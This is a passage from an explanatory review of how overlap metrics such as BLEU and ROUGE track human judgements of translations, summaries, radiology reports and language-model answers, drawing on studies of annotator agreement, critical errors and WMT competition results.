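The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each correlation is based on at most seven data points, and Reiter and Belz note that none would be significant if they corrected for the number of comparisons. The experts' judgments of clarity and accuracy may also have influenced each other, since their individual ratings for the two correlated at 0.58.

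In contrast, Stent, Marge and Singhai found in 2005 that metric scores for computer-generated paraphrases tracked human ratings of adequacy but not of fluency. Reiter and Belz suspect this happened because the original sentence was the only reference. A paraphrase that barely changes the original usually keeps its meaning, so overlap was a reasonable guide to adequacy in that study, but it is no longer reliable when the few changed words include a "not".

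### How far do the experts agree?

All these comparisons treat human scores as the standard, but the people who give the scores often disagree. In the forecast study, one expert's average mark was 4.17, while the average for all the experts was 3.06. That expert happened to rate four texts from one system and only one from another, which may have raised the first system's score. Reiter and Belz changed the design of their second experiment so that everyone rated the same number of texts from each system.

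The MQM translators also differed in how severely they scored. Among the six who marked Chinese-to-English translations, the most lenient averaged 3.50 points per segment and the most severe 6.27. That 2.77-point gap is larger than the difference between the best human translation and the best machine system. It has little effect on comparisons between systems, because each translator marked all ten systems' translations of the same documents. But a score of 5 for a single text could result from the quality of the text or the severity of the translator. Freitag and colleagues estimated that with one rating per sentence, a reliable ranking would need about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English.

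Agreement is also low in more recent data. Almaghout and colleagues examined translations from the 2023 competition that annotators had marked in three independent rounds. They measured agreement on MQM scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was well below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. They found the same pattern in their own collection of web texts in 70 language pairs, which different professional annotators had marked.

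They also compared the errors that the annotators had highlighted, using F1, where 1 would mean that two rounds matched completely:

| What had to match | F1 between rounds |
|---|---|
| Highlighted text overlaps at all | 0.51 |
| Overlaps, and both call it major | 0.45 |
| Overlaps, and both call it minor | 0.33 |
| Overlaps, and both call it a mistranslation | 0.37 |
| Both find no errors in the segment | 0.10 |

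Much of the disagreement is about small imperfections. The segments were several paragraphs long, and two careful readers will seldom agree that a nearly perfect translation of that length needs no improvement. But agreement on major errors was also below one half, so a single expert's marking is not a reliable record of the serious errors in a text.

Some of the gap comes from errors that annotators overlook. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) had experts revise error markings made by people or by software, and the markings improved in both cases. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) had professional translators mark two translations of the same source side by side. According to Almaghout and colleagues, this made the annotators agree more and mark errors more consistently.

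The question judges are asked matters at least as much as their training. Annotators in the *MUTT* study rated captions and their negations inconsistently when asked only how related the two were. A judge of fluency has no reason to mark down "should take this medicine", since it is good English. But ordinary raters mostly agreed about the swapped sentences of Zhang, Baldridge and He when asked whether the meaning was the same. Those raters had two short sentences to compare and one thing to decide, while an MQM annotator has to search several paragraphs for every kind of error and grade each one.

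## Does this happen in the output of real systems?

Researchers planted most of the errors described so far, usually one per text. Real systems often make several mistakes at once, in texts that also differ from the reference in harmless ways. An overlap metric can therefore give a false text a high score or a correct text a low one. A correlation between scores and human judgements doesn't separate these two failures, and few studies have counted how often a false text gets a high score.

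### Patents: a better BLEU score and a worse human score

Tan, Dehdari and van Genabith, in *An Awkward Disparity between BLEU / RIBES Scores and Human Judgements*, describe a system for translating patents from Korean into Japanese. They entered it in a 2015 competition, whose organisers compared it with a baseline system of their own. Five crowdworkers saw each source sentence with both translations and voted for the better one or for a tie. The majority vote decided whether the new system had won, lost or tied on that sentence, and its overall human score was

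human score = 100 × (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

A system would score +100 if it won every sentence and −100 if it lost every sentence. The table also includes RIBES, the word-order metric that Isozaki and colleagues developed.

| System | BLEU | RIBES | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.692 | 0.941 | 0 |
| Rebuilt copy of the baseline | 0.702 | 0.943 | +3.50 |
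| Tan and colleagues' system | 0.852 | 0.952 | −17.75 |

The new system's BLEU score was 0.16 higher than the baseline's, but it lost more sentences than it won in the voting. The difference, as a percentage of the comparisons, was −17.75. The rebuilt baseline should have scored about zero, so its +3.50 gives a rough idea of the noise in the voting, and the new system's result is well outside that.

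One test sentence gives a material's melting temperature as 89.9 °C and its crystallisation temperature as 72 °C. The new system swapped the two values. The baseline had both values right, but it wrote the labels partly in Japanese where the reference had "Tmelt" and "Tcryst". BLEU was 0.533 for the wrong translation and 0.588 for the correct one, a small gap for an error that would make the sentence useless to an engineer. RIBES was higher for the wrong translation, at 0.940 against 0.863. All five crowdworkers voted for the baseline.

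In a second sentence, a correct translation lost points because of its spelling. The Japanese word for "each", *sorezore*, can be written 夫々 or それぞれ. The reference and the new system used the first spelling, which is usual in patents, and the baseline used the second. This was the only relevant difference between the two translations, yet BLEU was 0.640 for the new system and 0.433 for the baseline. Judging by the published precisions, 18 of the new system's 20 words matched the reference, compared with 16 of the baseline's 19. The program apparently counted the two characters of 夫々 as separate words, so the new system got two matches for using the reference's spelling. The crowdworkers again preferred the baseline.

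That preference is also a reason to be cautious about the overall result, because the judges were not patent specialists, who might well have preferred 夫々. Tan and colleagues list such differences of taste among the likely causes of the gap, and they did not count how many of the losing sentences had the wrong meaning. Their result does show that BLEU can rise by 0.16 while readers like the output less. Conversely, in a 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute, people rated one system highly despite its poor BLEU score.

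### Posts translated with the opposite sentiment

Facebook's translation service once turned a West Bank man's "good morning" into "attack them", which led to his arrest (Saadany and Orăsan, 2021, *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*).

Saadany and Orăsan studied translations by Twitter's built-in service. It translated one Arabic post as "People are dead, starving in your presence, may God forgive you", when the writer had asked God *not* to forgive. METEOR scored a correct translation higher, but only by 0.99 to 0.91, a small penalty for turning a curse into a blessing. BLEU can get the order wrong. They suggest an alternative translation that keeps the "not" but uses "hungry" instead of "starving". Ignoring punctuation, it gets a BLEU score of 0.735 against their reference, while the translation that drops the "not" gets 0.777.

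Two more of their examples have exactly the same BLEU score:

| Reference | Translation | Sentiment | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is this amount of happiness, I don't understand!" | "What is this amount of anger, I don't get it!" | reversed | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| "Sweetie like clouds, always fill me with joy." | "My love is like clouds, always fill me with joy." | kept | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

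The translation that turns happiness into anger scores as high as the acceptable one on BLEU and higher on the other two metrics. (The METEOR scores are well below what the 2005 formulas would give, so they are best compared only with each other.)

The full collection had 1,700 posts. Five native speakers, all computational linguists, marked whether each translation conveyed the sentiment of the original. Among the 300 posts translated from Arabic and Spanish into English, translations with the wrong sentiment scored on average only 0.07 lower on METEOR and 0.08 lower on BERTScore than the others. For the 1,400 English posts, average METEOR scores were about the same whether the translation had zero, one or two sentiment errors. That comparison was less direct, because Saadany and Orăsan had to translate the foreign text back into English before scoring it. They checked that each error was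 still present in the English version.

Of the 1,700 translations, 696 misrepresented the sentiment. The posts came from collections on emotion and aggression, and exactly half of the 300 translations into English had an error, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often Twitter's service got the sentiment wrong. The study reports averages, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong translations outscored correct ones.

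*Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) compares metric scores with human judgement on 300 translated posts whose only errors were in the words that carry the sentiment. BLEU's correlation was 0.16, and METEOR and BERTScore had higher correlations. Three quarters of the translations had critical errors, and a correlation tends to be low when most of the texts are similarly bad, so BLEU's may be higher on a more varied set.

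High average scores for bad translations are also hard to interpret without scores for good translations to compare them with. In *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024), translations of Arabic posts about mental health averaged 0.56 on METEOR and 0.91 on BERTScore although they contained critical errors. BERTScore often gives high scores even to unrelated texts, so the 0.91 is less alarming than it looks.

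In *Critical error categories and examples*, Specia asked professional translators to mark five kinds of error as critical: reversed sentiment and errors involving abusive language, safety, names, and numbers or units. In one of the safety examples, "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" becomes "Shake hands, or you will catch the coronavirus". With the original as the reference and punctuation removed, the dangerous version scores 0.742 on BLEU. Specia also gives examples that translators should accept, such as "Today it will be 32 Fahrenheit" for "Today it will be 0 Celsius", which scores lower, at 0.508.

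### Summaries that misstate the article

A news article reported that Brady Olson, a teacher, tackled a student who opened fire at a school. A summarisation system wrote that Olson "opened fire on Monday morning". Every word of the system's sentence occurs in the article, but the system joined the teacher's name to a phrase about the gunman.

This example comes from a check of 200 summaries reported in *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019). All came from abstractive systems, which compose new sentences instead of copying whole ones from the article. Sixty of the summaries (30 per cent) had factual errors.

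A separate experiment used 100 news articles and 13 systems' summaries of each. Five people rated every summary for relevance, fluency, coherence and consistency (whether its facts agreed with the article). With a single reference, the correlation with the consistency ratings was 0.08 for ROUGE-1, 0.03 for ROUGE-2 and 0.07 for ROUGE-L. The correlations were even lower with five or ten references.

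Factual errors cannot fully explain the low correlations, because those with relevance were just as low, between 0.03 and 0.07, and one would expect ROUGE to track at least the choice of content. The raters were ordinary English speakers giving overall marks, and noise in their ratings may have lowered all the correlations.

The references are another reason. Kryściński and colleagues asked people to summarise articles and highlight the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, but at least three of the five annotators agreed on only 0.6 important sentences per article. Two accurate summaries can therefore report different facts, and the one that differs from the reference will score low. Some references also contain stray text from the web pages they came from, such as links to other articles. This affected about 4 per cent of the test summaries in one widely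 used collection, drawn from CNN and the Daily Mail. A system that correctly leaves such text out loses recall.

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) had people mark individual errors instead of rating whole summaries. The study used 2,250 summaries written by nine systems. The articles came from the CNN and Daily Mail collection and from XSum, where each summary is one sentence long. Three trained crowdworkers read each sentence, decided whether it was factual and, if not, chose the type of error. On a sample of 201 sentences, the majority verdict agreed closely with an expert's (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

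Sixty per cent of the summaries had at least one factual error, but the rate was 43 per cent for CNN and Daily Mail articles and 92 per cent for XSum. Any metric that scored XSum summaries lower on average would therefore seem to detect errors. To prevent this, Pagnoni and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which remove the effect of the collection and of the system. The results for factuality were:

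| Metric | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 |
| METEOR | 0.14 |

These correlations are statistically significant, but even 0.14 corresponds to only 2 per cent of the variation in factuality. The best metric in the study, a version of BERTScore that compares the summary with the article, reached only 0.27.

Pagnoni and colleagues then left out one broad class of error at a time and recalculated the correlations. ROUGE-L's correlation came mostly from statements with no basis in the article. That fits the controlled tests, in which the overlap metrics did best at detecting added words. For errors about who did what to whom, or when and where, such as the false sentence about the teacher, ROUGE-L's correlation was negative, so these errors made its scores a worse guide to factuality.

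The systems date from 2015 to 2020, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current systems. Even if current systems make fewer errors, ROUGE would be no better at detecting the ones that remain.

Neither study counted how often a false summary outscored a true one. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) did, but with errors that people wrote. Crowdworkers took human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and made the smallest edit that would introduce one false statement, such as replacing "urged" with "discouraged". The original summaries are normally used as the references, so Ma and colleagues scored both versions against the article instead. The table covers the 693 pairs for which they told the crowdworkers what type of error to write.

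| | BLEU | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| True version scores higher, all errors | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| True version scores higher, error uses information from the article | 51.5% | 57.1% |
| True version scores higher, error brings in outside information | 76.2% | 77.7% |
| A random true summary scores higher than a random false one | 50.6% | 53.2% |

In about a third of the pairs, the false version scored at least as high as the true one. Errors that reused information from the article were harder to detect, as expected with a metric that rewards words from the article. The last row is closer to real use, where a system produces only one summary and there is no corrected version to compare it with. On that test, BLEU did no better than chance. Scores differed much more from one summary to another than they dropped because of the error.

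BLEU has a particular problem here because an article is much longer than its summary. If it is five times as long, the brevity penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − 5), or 0.018. Adding one word to a 50-word summary then raises that multiplier by about 10 per cent, which can outweigh the loss from n-grams that no longer match. This may be why BLEU was right on only 39.7 per cent of the pairs with a wrong verb or relation made from information in the article.

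### Radiologists' error counts

To test a metric for X-ray reports, researchers often ask radiologists to count the errors in each generated report and mark which ones are clinically significant. A useful metric should give lower scores to reports with a larger number of significant errors.

In *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), radiologists did this for 624 generated reports, three for each of 208 examinations. The table shows rank correlations between the metrics' scores and the number of significant errors. A negative correlation is good because it means that reports with more errors scored lower. The GREEN metric uses a language model to find errors.

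| Metric | All reports together | Reports on the same examination |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.183 | −0.195 |
| BERTScore | −0.027 | −0.160 |
| ROUGE | −0.038 | – |
| BLEU | 0.034 | −0.153 |

Across all the reports, neither BLEU nor ROUGE had a statistically significant relationship with the number of serious errors. When Xu and colleagues compared only reports on the same examination, BLEU had a weak but significant one. (They list only the top three metrics for that comparison, and ROUGE was not among them. It did come second, at −0.215, when they looked only at impressions, the short conclusions of the reports.)

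The difference between the two columns makes sense, because references vary in length and in how conventional their wording is. A BLEU score of 0.2 may therefore be good for one examination and poor for another. Comparing reports on the same examination removes this variation, but a hospital looking for unsafe reports would have to compare scores across patients, where BLEU gave no useful information.

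Specialised metrics can also do poorly in pooled comparisons. CheXbert, which checks whether two reports mention the same 14 categories of finding, had a correlation of 0.074 in the wrong direction, so reports with more significant errors scored slightly higher.

In *RadOT-Eval* (2026), which uses a different set of 100 report pairs with error counts, CheXbert did much better. These correlations are rank correlations again, but here a higher figure is better:

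| | All errors | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.108 | 0.096 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.292 | 0.162 |
| CheXbert | 0.492 | 0.413 |
| GREEN | 0.570 | 0.433 |
| Count from the reference alone | 0.474 | 0.201 |

With 100 pairs, a correlation of about 0.1 is indistinguishable from zero. As a check on the test, the bottom row uses only a count taken from the reference and ignores the generated report. This count still predicted the number of errors better than BLEU or BLEU-2 did, presumably because a longer list of findings leaves more to get wrong.

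*RadMatch* (2026) describes BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR as "penalizing paraphrase yet missing factual errors". Either fault would weaken a metric's correlation with error counts, and a single score can't distinguish between them. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) therefore tests separately whether metrics detect significant errors and whether they tolerate harmless changes, using the pairs of reports that Li and colleagues built.

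Error counts are also a limited standard, because a metric can correlate with the totals without detecting the same errors. Li and colleagues point out that in one widely used collection, six radiologists recorded only the number of errors and gave no explanations. None of these studies reports how often a real system's radiology report got a high BLEU or ROUGE score despite a significant error.

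### When ROUGE decides which answers are right

Some researchers go further and use ROUGE to decide whether a language model's answer is true. They do this when they test hallucination detectors, programs that try to flag false answers without looking them up. A detector might measure how unsure the model was of its words, or how much its answers vary when asked the same question several times. Testing a detector requires knowing which answers are false, so many studies compare each answer with a short reference answer and label it false if its ROUGE-L score is below a threshold. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists four papers from 2024 that did this, with thresholds of 0.3 or 0.5.

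*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a threshold of 0.3 for ROUGE-L F1. In one example, a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and it answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". One of the model's 12 words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.154. Because this is below 0.3, the answer is labelled "false".

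The same happens to any long answer when the reference is a single word. If an answer of n words includes that word once,

F1 = 2 / (n + 1)

When the reference is a single word, a five-word answer containing it has an F1 of 0.333 and a six-word answer has 0.286, so every correct answer longer than five words fails. A wrong answer can pass if it is short. For a question about how many episodes a television season had, the model's output was "23 episodes" and the reference was "24 episodes". Half of the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the answer is labeled "true".

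Three people checked 200 answers by Mistral, a small open language model. The researchers deliberately chose answers on which ROUGE disagreed with GPT-4o mini, a language model they had instructed to judge whether each answer was correct, so the rates below don't apply to ordinary answers. By the three people's judgement, ROUGE correctly labelled 95.7 per cent of the false answers, but only 40.1 per cent of the answers it labelled false were false. One passage of the paper describes the opposite pattern, but its abstract and results table agree with these figures. GPT-4o mini's labels agreed with the human ones much better, with a score of 0.723 against 0.142 for ROUGE.

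Rejecting long answers lowered Mistral's apparent accuracy on three sets of questions. The model had an instruction to be brief but no sample answers to imitate.

| Questions | Correct according to ROUGE | Correct according to GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| SQuAD | 5.8% | 25.3% |
| TriviaQA | 29.0% | 64.8% |

With five sample answers in the prompt, the NQ-Open figures became 20.9 and 35.8 per cent, probably because Mistral then wrote answers in a form closer to the references. The imbalance was reversed in one setting, where ROUGE accepted 22.0 per cent of the SQuAD answers from another model, Llama, and GPT-4o mini accepted only 18.3 per cent. ROUGE must therefore have accepted some answers that GPT-4o mini rejected.

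Bad labels also distorted the results for the detectors. The next table gives the chance that a detector rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The answers are Mistral's responses to the NQ-Open questions, again without samples.

| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE labels | GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | how improbable the model's own words were | 0.852 | 0.584 |
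| EigenScore | how far several answers differ inside the model | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | how far several answers differ in meaning | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length | number of words in the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Perplexity looked like a good detector with ROUGE labels but was only slightly better than guessing with the other labels. The paper reports a drop of 45.9 per cent, measured relative to the lower figure. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31 per cent.

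Length explains much of this. Counting words predicted the ROUGE labels better than any of the three proper detectors did, because ROUGE had labelled nearly all the long answers false. A detector that responds to length will score well on these labels whether or not it can recognise a false statement. False answers did tend to be longer, so length is somewhat useful, but 0.634 is far below 0.934.

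ROUGE labels did not inflate every score. For Llama, averaged over the three sets of questions, perplexity scored 0.715 with ROUGE labels and 0.725 with GPT-4o mini's, while semantic entropy scored 0.751 and 0.760. The corrected figures also depend on GPT-4o mini's labels, which are better than ROUGE's but far from perfect.

Valjakka and colleagues counted the wrong texts that passed in an ordinary sample, which most of the other studies did not do. They picked 300 questions at random from three collections and had three small models answer each one. A person labelled all 900 answers, consulting outside sources where the reference answer wasn't enough. A second person labelled 300 of them independently, and the two agreed well (kappa = 0.81). An answer counted as wrong if it contradicted the reference or included any specific false detail, even if its main point was right.

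For each model, they chose the threshold that agreed best with the human labels on two thirds of the answers, instead of fixing it at 0.3, and tested it on the remaining third. They repeated this until every answer had been in the test portion. The thresholds were typically only 0.03 to 0.07, because the models wrote long answers and the references were short.

| Model | Wrong answers that passed | Right answers labelled wrong |
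|---|---|---|
| Llama | 68 of 134 | 25 of 166 |
| Gemma | 46 of 114 | 26 of 186 |
| Mistral | 81 of 153 | 12 of 147 |
| All three | 195 of 401 (49%) | 63 of 499 (13%) |

Even with a threshold tuned in its favour, ROUGE-L passed almost half of the wrong answers. They needed a score of only 0.08 to pass, but many of the right answers scored no higher than they did. Raising the threshold to 0.3 would catch more of the wrong answers, but it would also reject more right ones, as in the *Pride and Prejudice* example.

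## Why have the scores seemed to agree with human ratings?

The BLEU paper reported correlations of 0.96 and 0.99 with human judgments, yet overlap metrics often score a false text as high as a true one. Both findings can be right because the correlations used average scores for whole systems, while the tests that found these errors compared single texts. Averaging removes some, but not all, of a metric's mistakes.

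### What averaging removes

The table uses invented numbers for three translation systems that translate the same four sentences. Each system produces two ordinary translations, one correct translation in unusual wording and one that reverses the meaning. Each cell gives a human rating followed by an overlap score, both out of 100.

| Sentence | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 / 36 (reworded) | 70 / 55 | 50 / 40 |
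| 2 | 10 / 68 (reversed) | 70 / 25 (reworded) | 50 / 40 |
| 3 | 90 / 70 | 10 / 53 (reversed) | 50 / 12 (reworded) |
| 4 | 90 / 70 | 70 / 55 | 10 / 36 (reversed) |
| Average | 70 / 61 | 55 / 47 | 40 / 32 |

The metric scores the better translation higher in six of the 12 comparisons between two systems on the same sentence, which is no better than chance. But its average scores rank the systems correctly and correlate with the average human ratings at more than 0.999. The metric deducts almost nothing for a reversed meaning, but each system reversed the meaning of one sentence, so all three get about the same undeserved credit. The three systems also lose about the same amount for unusual wording.

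The scores stop agreeing with human ratings if one system makes more of these errors than the others. If system A also reversed the meaning of sentence 3 and got an overlap score of 68 for it, its human average would fall to 50, below system B's. Its overlap average would fall only to 60.5, still the highest.

The agreement also breaks down if one system has its own way of wording things. Suppose people rate system D at 90 on every sentence, but its free wording gets an average overlap score of 34. It would rank first by human rating and third by the metric, and the correlation across the four systems would be 0.12.

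A longer test set would not fix either problem, because it reduces only chance effects, which shrink with the square root of the number of sentences. In the BLEU paper, scores for blocks of 25 sentences had a standard deviation of up to 0.039, so the average of 20 such blocks would have a standard error of only about 0.009. Averaging over those 500 sentences is enough to smooth out chance differences in wording. But if a system habitually words things differently from the references, or often drops a "not", the effect on its average score is the same with 50,000 sentences as with 500.

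### The best entry came sixth

An entry much like system D took part in NIST's 2005 evaluation. Callison-Burch and colleagues analysed the results for Arabic-to-English translation. Two English speakers, who did not consult the Arabic, rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency. They then saw a human reference and rated how much of its meaning the translation conveyed. The entry that people ranked first came sixth on BLEU.

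That entry was not fully automatic. English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. The other six entries were statistical systems that assembled sentences from translated phrases. They were trained on the same collection of texts, and most were tuned to get high BLEU scores.

The table shows R², the share of the variation in the human scores that BLEU accounts for.

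| | All seven entries | Without the human-aided entry |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Fluency | 0.002 | 0.742 |

The two translations about Kharazi's boycott came from this evaluation. The system that ranked second on BLEU produced the garbled one, and the human-aided entry produced the correct one, which the judges much preferred. The garbled translation matched 20 bigrams and the correct one 19, and both matched 15 trigrams, so BLEU had almost no basis for scoring the correct one higher.

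The 0.87 is based on only six systems, all built in much the same way. It suggests that BLEU can rank systems of one type, which probably make similar errors at similar rates, but it doesn't show that BLEU detects those errors.

Callison-Burch and colleagues then tested whether the type of system mattered. They compared French-to-English translations by Systran, which uses hand-written rules, and two statistical systems. They trained one statistical system on only 1/64 of the data so that its BLEU score was just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran was far better than its BLEU score suggested.

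"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" considers BLEU suitable for tracking broad changes to a single system and for comparing systems of similar design. It advises against using BLEU to compare very different systems, or to look for improvements that affect only a few places in a test set. Fixing a missing "not" is usually such an improvement.

### The record up to 2020

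*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. It treats BLEU like a surrogate measure in medicine, such as the amount of virus in the blood. Such a measure is useful only if it predicts how patients will do. The review therefore uses medical thresholds, counting a correlation of at least 0.85 as high and one between 0.70 and 0.85 as medium.

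Most of the system-level correlations for machine translation were medium or high, but those for individual translations and for other kinds of text generation were poor. Reiter concluded that BLEU can help developers of translation systems reject bad ideas, but should not be the main evidence in a research paper.

Even the system-level correlations were unpredictable. WMT published figures for German and English news every year from 2007 to 2016. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human rankings was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English to German, it was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. The organisers changed the type of correlation in 2014, so the last figure isn't strictly comparable. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the output, and all of its correlations were low or negative.

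A few unusual systems can explain much of this variation. In the NIST evaluation, one good entry with unusual wording hid a strong correlation among the others. A very bad system can make a weak correlation look strong. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) studied the 2019 competition, in which raters scored translations from 0 to 100 for adequacy. They recalculated the correlations after removing outliers, meaning systems whose human scores were unusually far from the median.

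| Language pair | BLEU, all systems | BLEU, without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Chinese to English | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Lithuanian to English | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati to English | 0.83 | 0.97 |

One of the 22 English-to-German systems was so poor that every metric gave it a low score. When Mathur and colleagues drew random samples of ten systems, every metric they examined had a correlation with human ratings above 0.97 whenever the sample included that system. One metric, YiSi-2, had a correlation of 0.92 across all 22 systems but −0.01 without that system and one other outlier, so its scores could identify a terrible system but not rank the rest. The human translators in the original BLEU experiment had a similar effect.

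For Gujarati, removing the outlier instead raised BLEU's agreement with human ratings, because BLEU had overrated it. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that removing outliers in this case hides a real mistake by the metric.

Correlations for a handful of similar systems mean very little. Among the German-to-English systems, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for those that people ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems.

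Researchers more often use BLEU to compare two systems than to rank twenty. Papers usually multiply the score by 100 and report the difference in points, so 0.30 against 0.32 is a gain of 2 points. Mathur and colleagues checked 1,362 pairs of systems. When the BLEU difference was statistically significant but under 3 points, human raters found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. When it was 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were still of similar quality. Raters also found a significant difference in half of the pairs whose BLEU scores did not differ significantly. Mathur and colleagues concluded that a gain of 1 or 2 points, the size most papers report, reflects a real improvement only about half the time.

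A system that reversed one kidney warning in ten would lose 1.4 points. A developer who knew these figures could reasonably dismiss the loss as noise.

Fomicheva and Specia (2019) note in *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes* that the vast majority of metrics correlated with human rankings of systems at above 0.9. A high system-level correlation no longer distinguished good metrics from mediocre ones, so they tested metrics on single sentences instead. They found that metrics do worse on bad translations than on good ones, although many researchers had assumed the opposite because metrics mark good translations down for legitimate differences in wording. Bad translations contain more errors of more kinds, and the effect of each error is hard to measure. The human raters were also less consistent on bad translations.

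### BLEU in recent competitions

The organisers of WMT's metric evaluation subtitled their 2022 report "Stop Using BLEU" and described neural metrics as better and more robust (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*).

The 2025 results were less clear. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that, for most language pairs, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and then gave it an overall score from 0 to 100. For two pairs they used MQM. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared these ratings with the scores of dozens of metrics.

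The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The system-level figure measures how well a metric agrees with the annotators about which of two systems is better and how certain that difference is. The segment-level figure is the share of pairs of translations of the same passage for which the metric and the annotators agree on which is better or agree that the two are equally good.

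| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, a language model asked for a score | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1, which compares word meanings with a language model | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| A model that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

BLEU beat COMET-22, a 2022 version of COMET, at both the segment and system levels. It was close to the best metric at the segment level, YiSi-1, but well behind the best at the system level, GPT-4.1.

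The model in the bottom row is given neither the source nor a reference, so it can't detect that a translation has dropped a "not". It still scored 0.494 at the segment level, against 0.543 for BLEU, so a metric can come fairly close to BLEU on this test without checking whether the translation keeps the source's meaning. GPT-4.1 did no better than that model at the segment level, although it was the best at ranking systems.

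Lavie and colleagues were surprised that the older metrics did so well, and they can only partly explain it. They had chosen difficult source texts and a wider range of languages than before. The segments were paragraph-length, and there were fewer of them.

Some developers had also tuned their translation systems to score well on learned metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only the systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level figure rose from 0.709 to 0.770. BLEU's barely changed, at 0.769, so it no longer led COMET-22. BLEU had benefited because few developers now optimise for it.

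BLEU also depends heavily on good references. The annotators ranked the human reference first in five language pairs and below several machine translations in three others. BLEU's system-level figure was 0.151 lower for those three pairs than for the five.

BLEU could rank systems well and still be poor at finding the worst translations. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric detected translations that annotators had scored below 10 out of 100, using the threshold that worked best for that metric. For English to Bhojpuri, where some systems produced a mixture of languages, BLEU's F1 was 39 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for a second human annotator.

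They also calculated how large a difference in BLEU has to be before one can trust it. A gap of 0.87 points is usually enough for a statistical test on the BLEU scores to find a significant difference, but it takes 3.0 points to be 80 per cent confident that human annotators would find one too. By the arithmetic for the kidney warning, a system whose output otherwise matched the references exactly would have to reverse more than one warning in five to lose 3 points.

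In 2026, the competition moved further from single scores. One task at WMT26 (2026) was to mark each error in a translation and label it minor or major. BLEU gives no such labels, and the organisers planned to use only neural models as baselines for the task. Their report on that year's metrics, listed in the conference programme on Machine Translate, is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". In *Pterodactyl*, which describes one of the entries, Garland (2026) notes that language models that judge translations without a reference have become more popular in recent competitions, but can be complex and costly to develop and run.

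### The case for overlap metrics

The best argument for BLEU is still its low cost. Callison-Burch and colleagues made this point in 2006, when the alternative was to pay people to rate texts, and it also holds when the alternative is a large language model. Once the references exist, a laptop can score thousands of texts in seconds.

The scores are also repeatable. The same texts always get the same BLEU score if the program splits and counts the words in the same way. Different programs did not always do so, and SacreBLEU, the standard implementation that Mathur and colleagues used, was created to address that problem.

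Readers can also trace a BLEU score back to particular words. When "take" replaced "avoid" in the kidney warning, the drop to 0.858 came entirely from ten n-grams, which a reader can list by hand. A learned metric may give a more accurate score, but it doesn't provide such a list.

The strongest recent evidence in BLEU's favour comes from training chatbots. Developers often train a language model to follow instructions using a reward model, a second model that has learned from human preferences to score answers. Reward models are expensive to build, so Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked in *BLEUBERI* whether BLEU could replace them.

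They began with 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two chatbots' answers and choose the one they prefer. They had other language models write reference answers, and checked how often each metric gave the higher score to the answer the user chose.

| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Smaller reward model | 76.7% |
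| Larger reward model | 77.6% |

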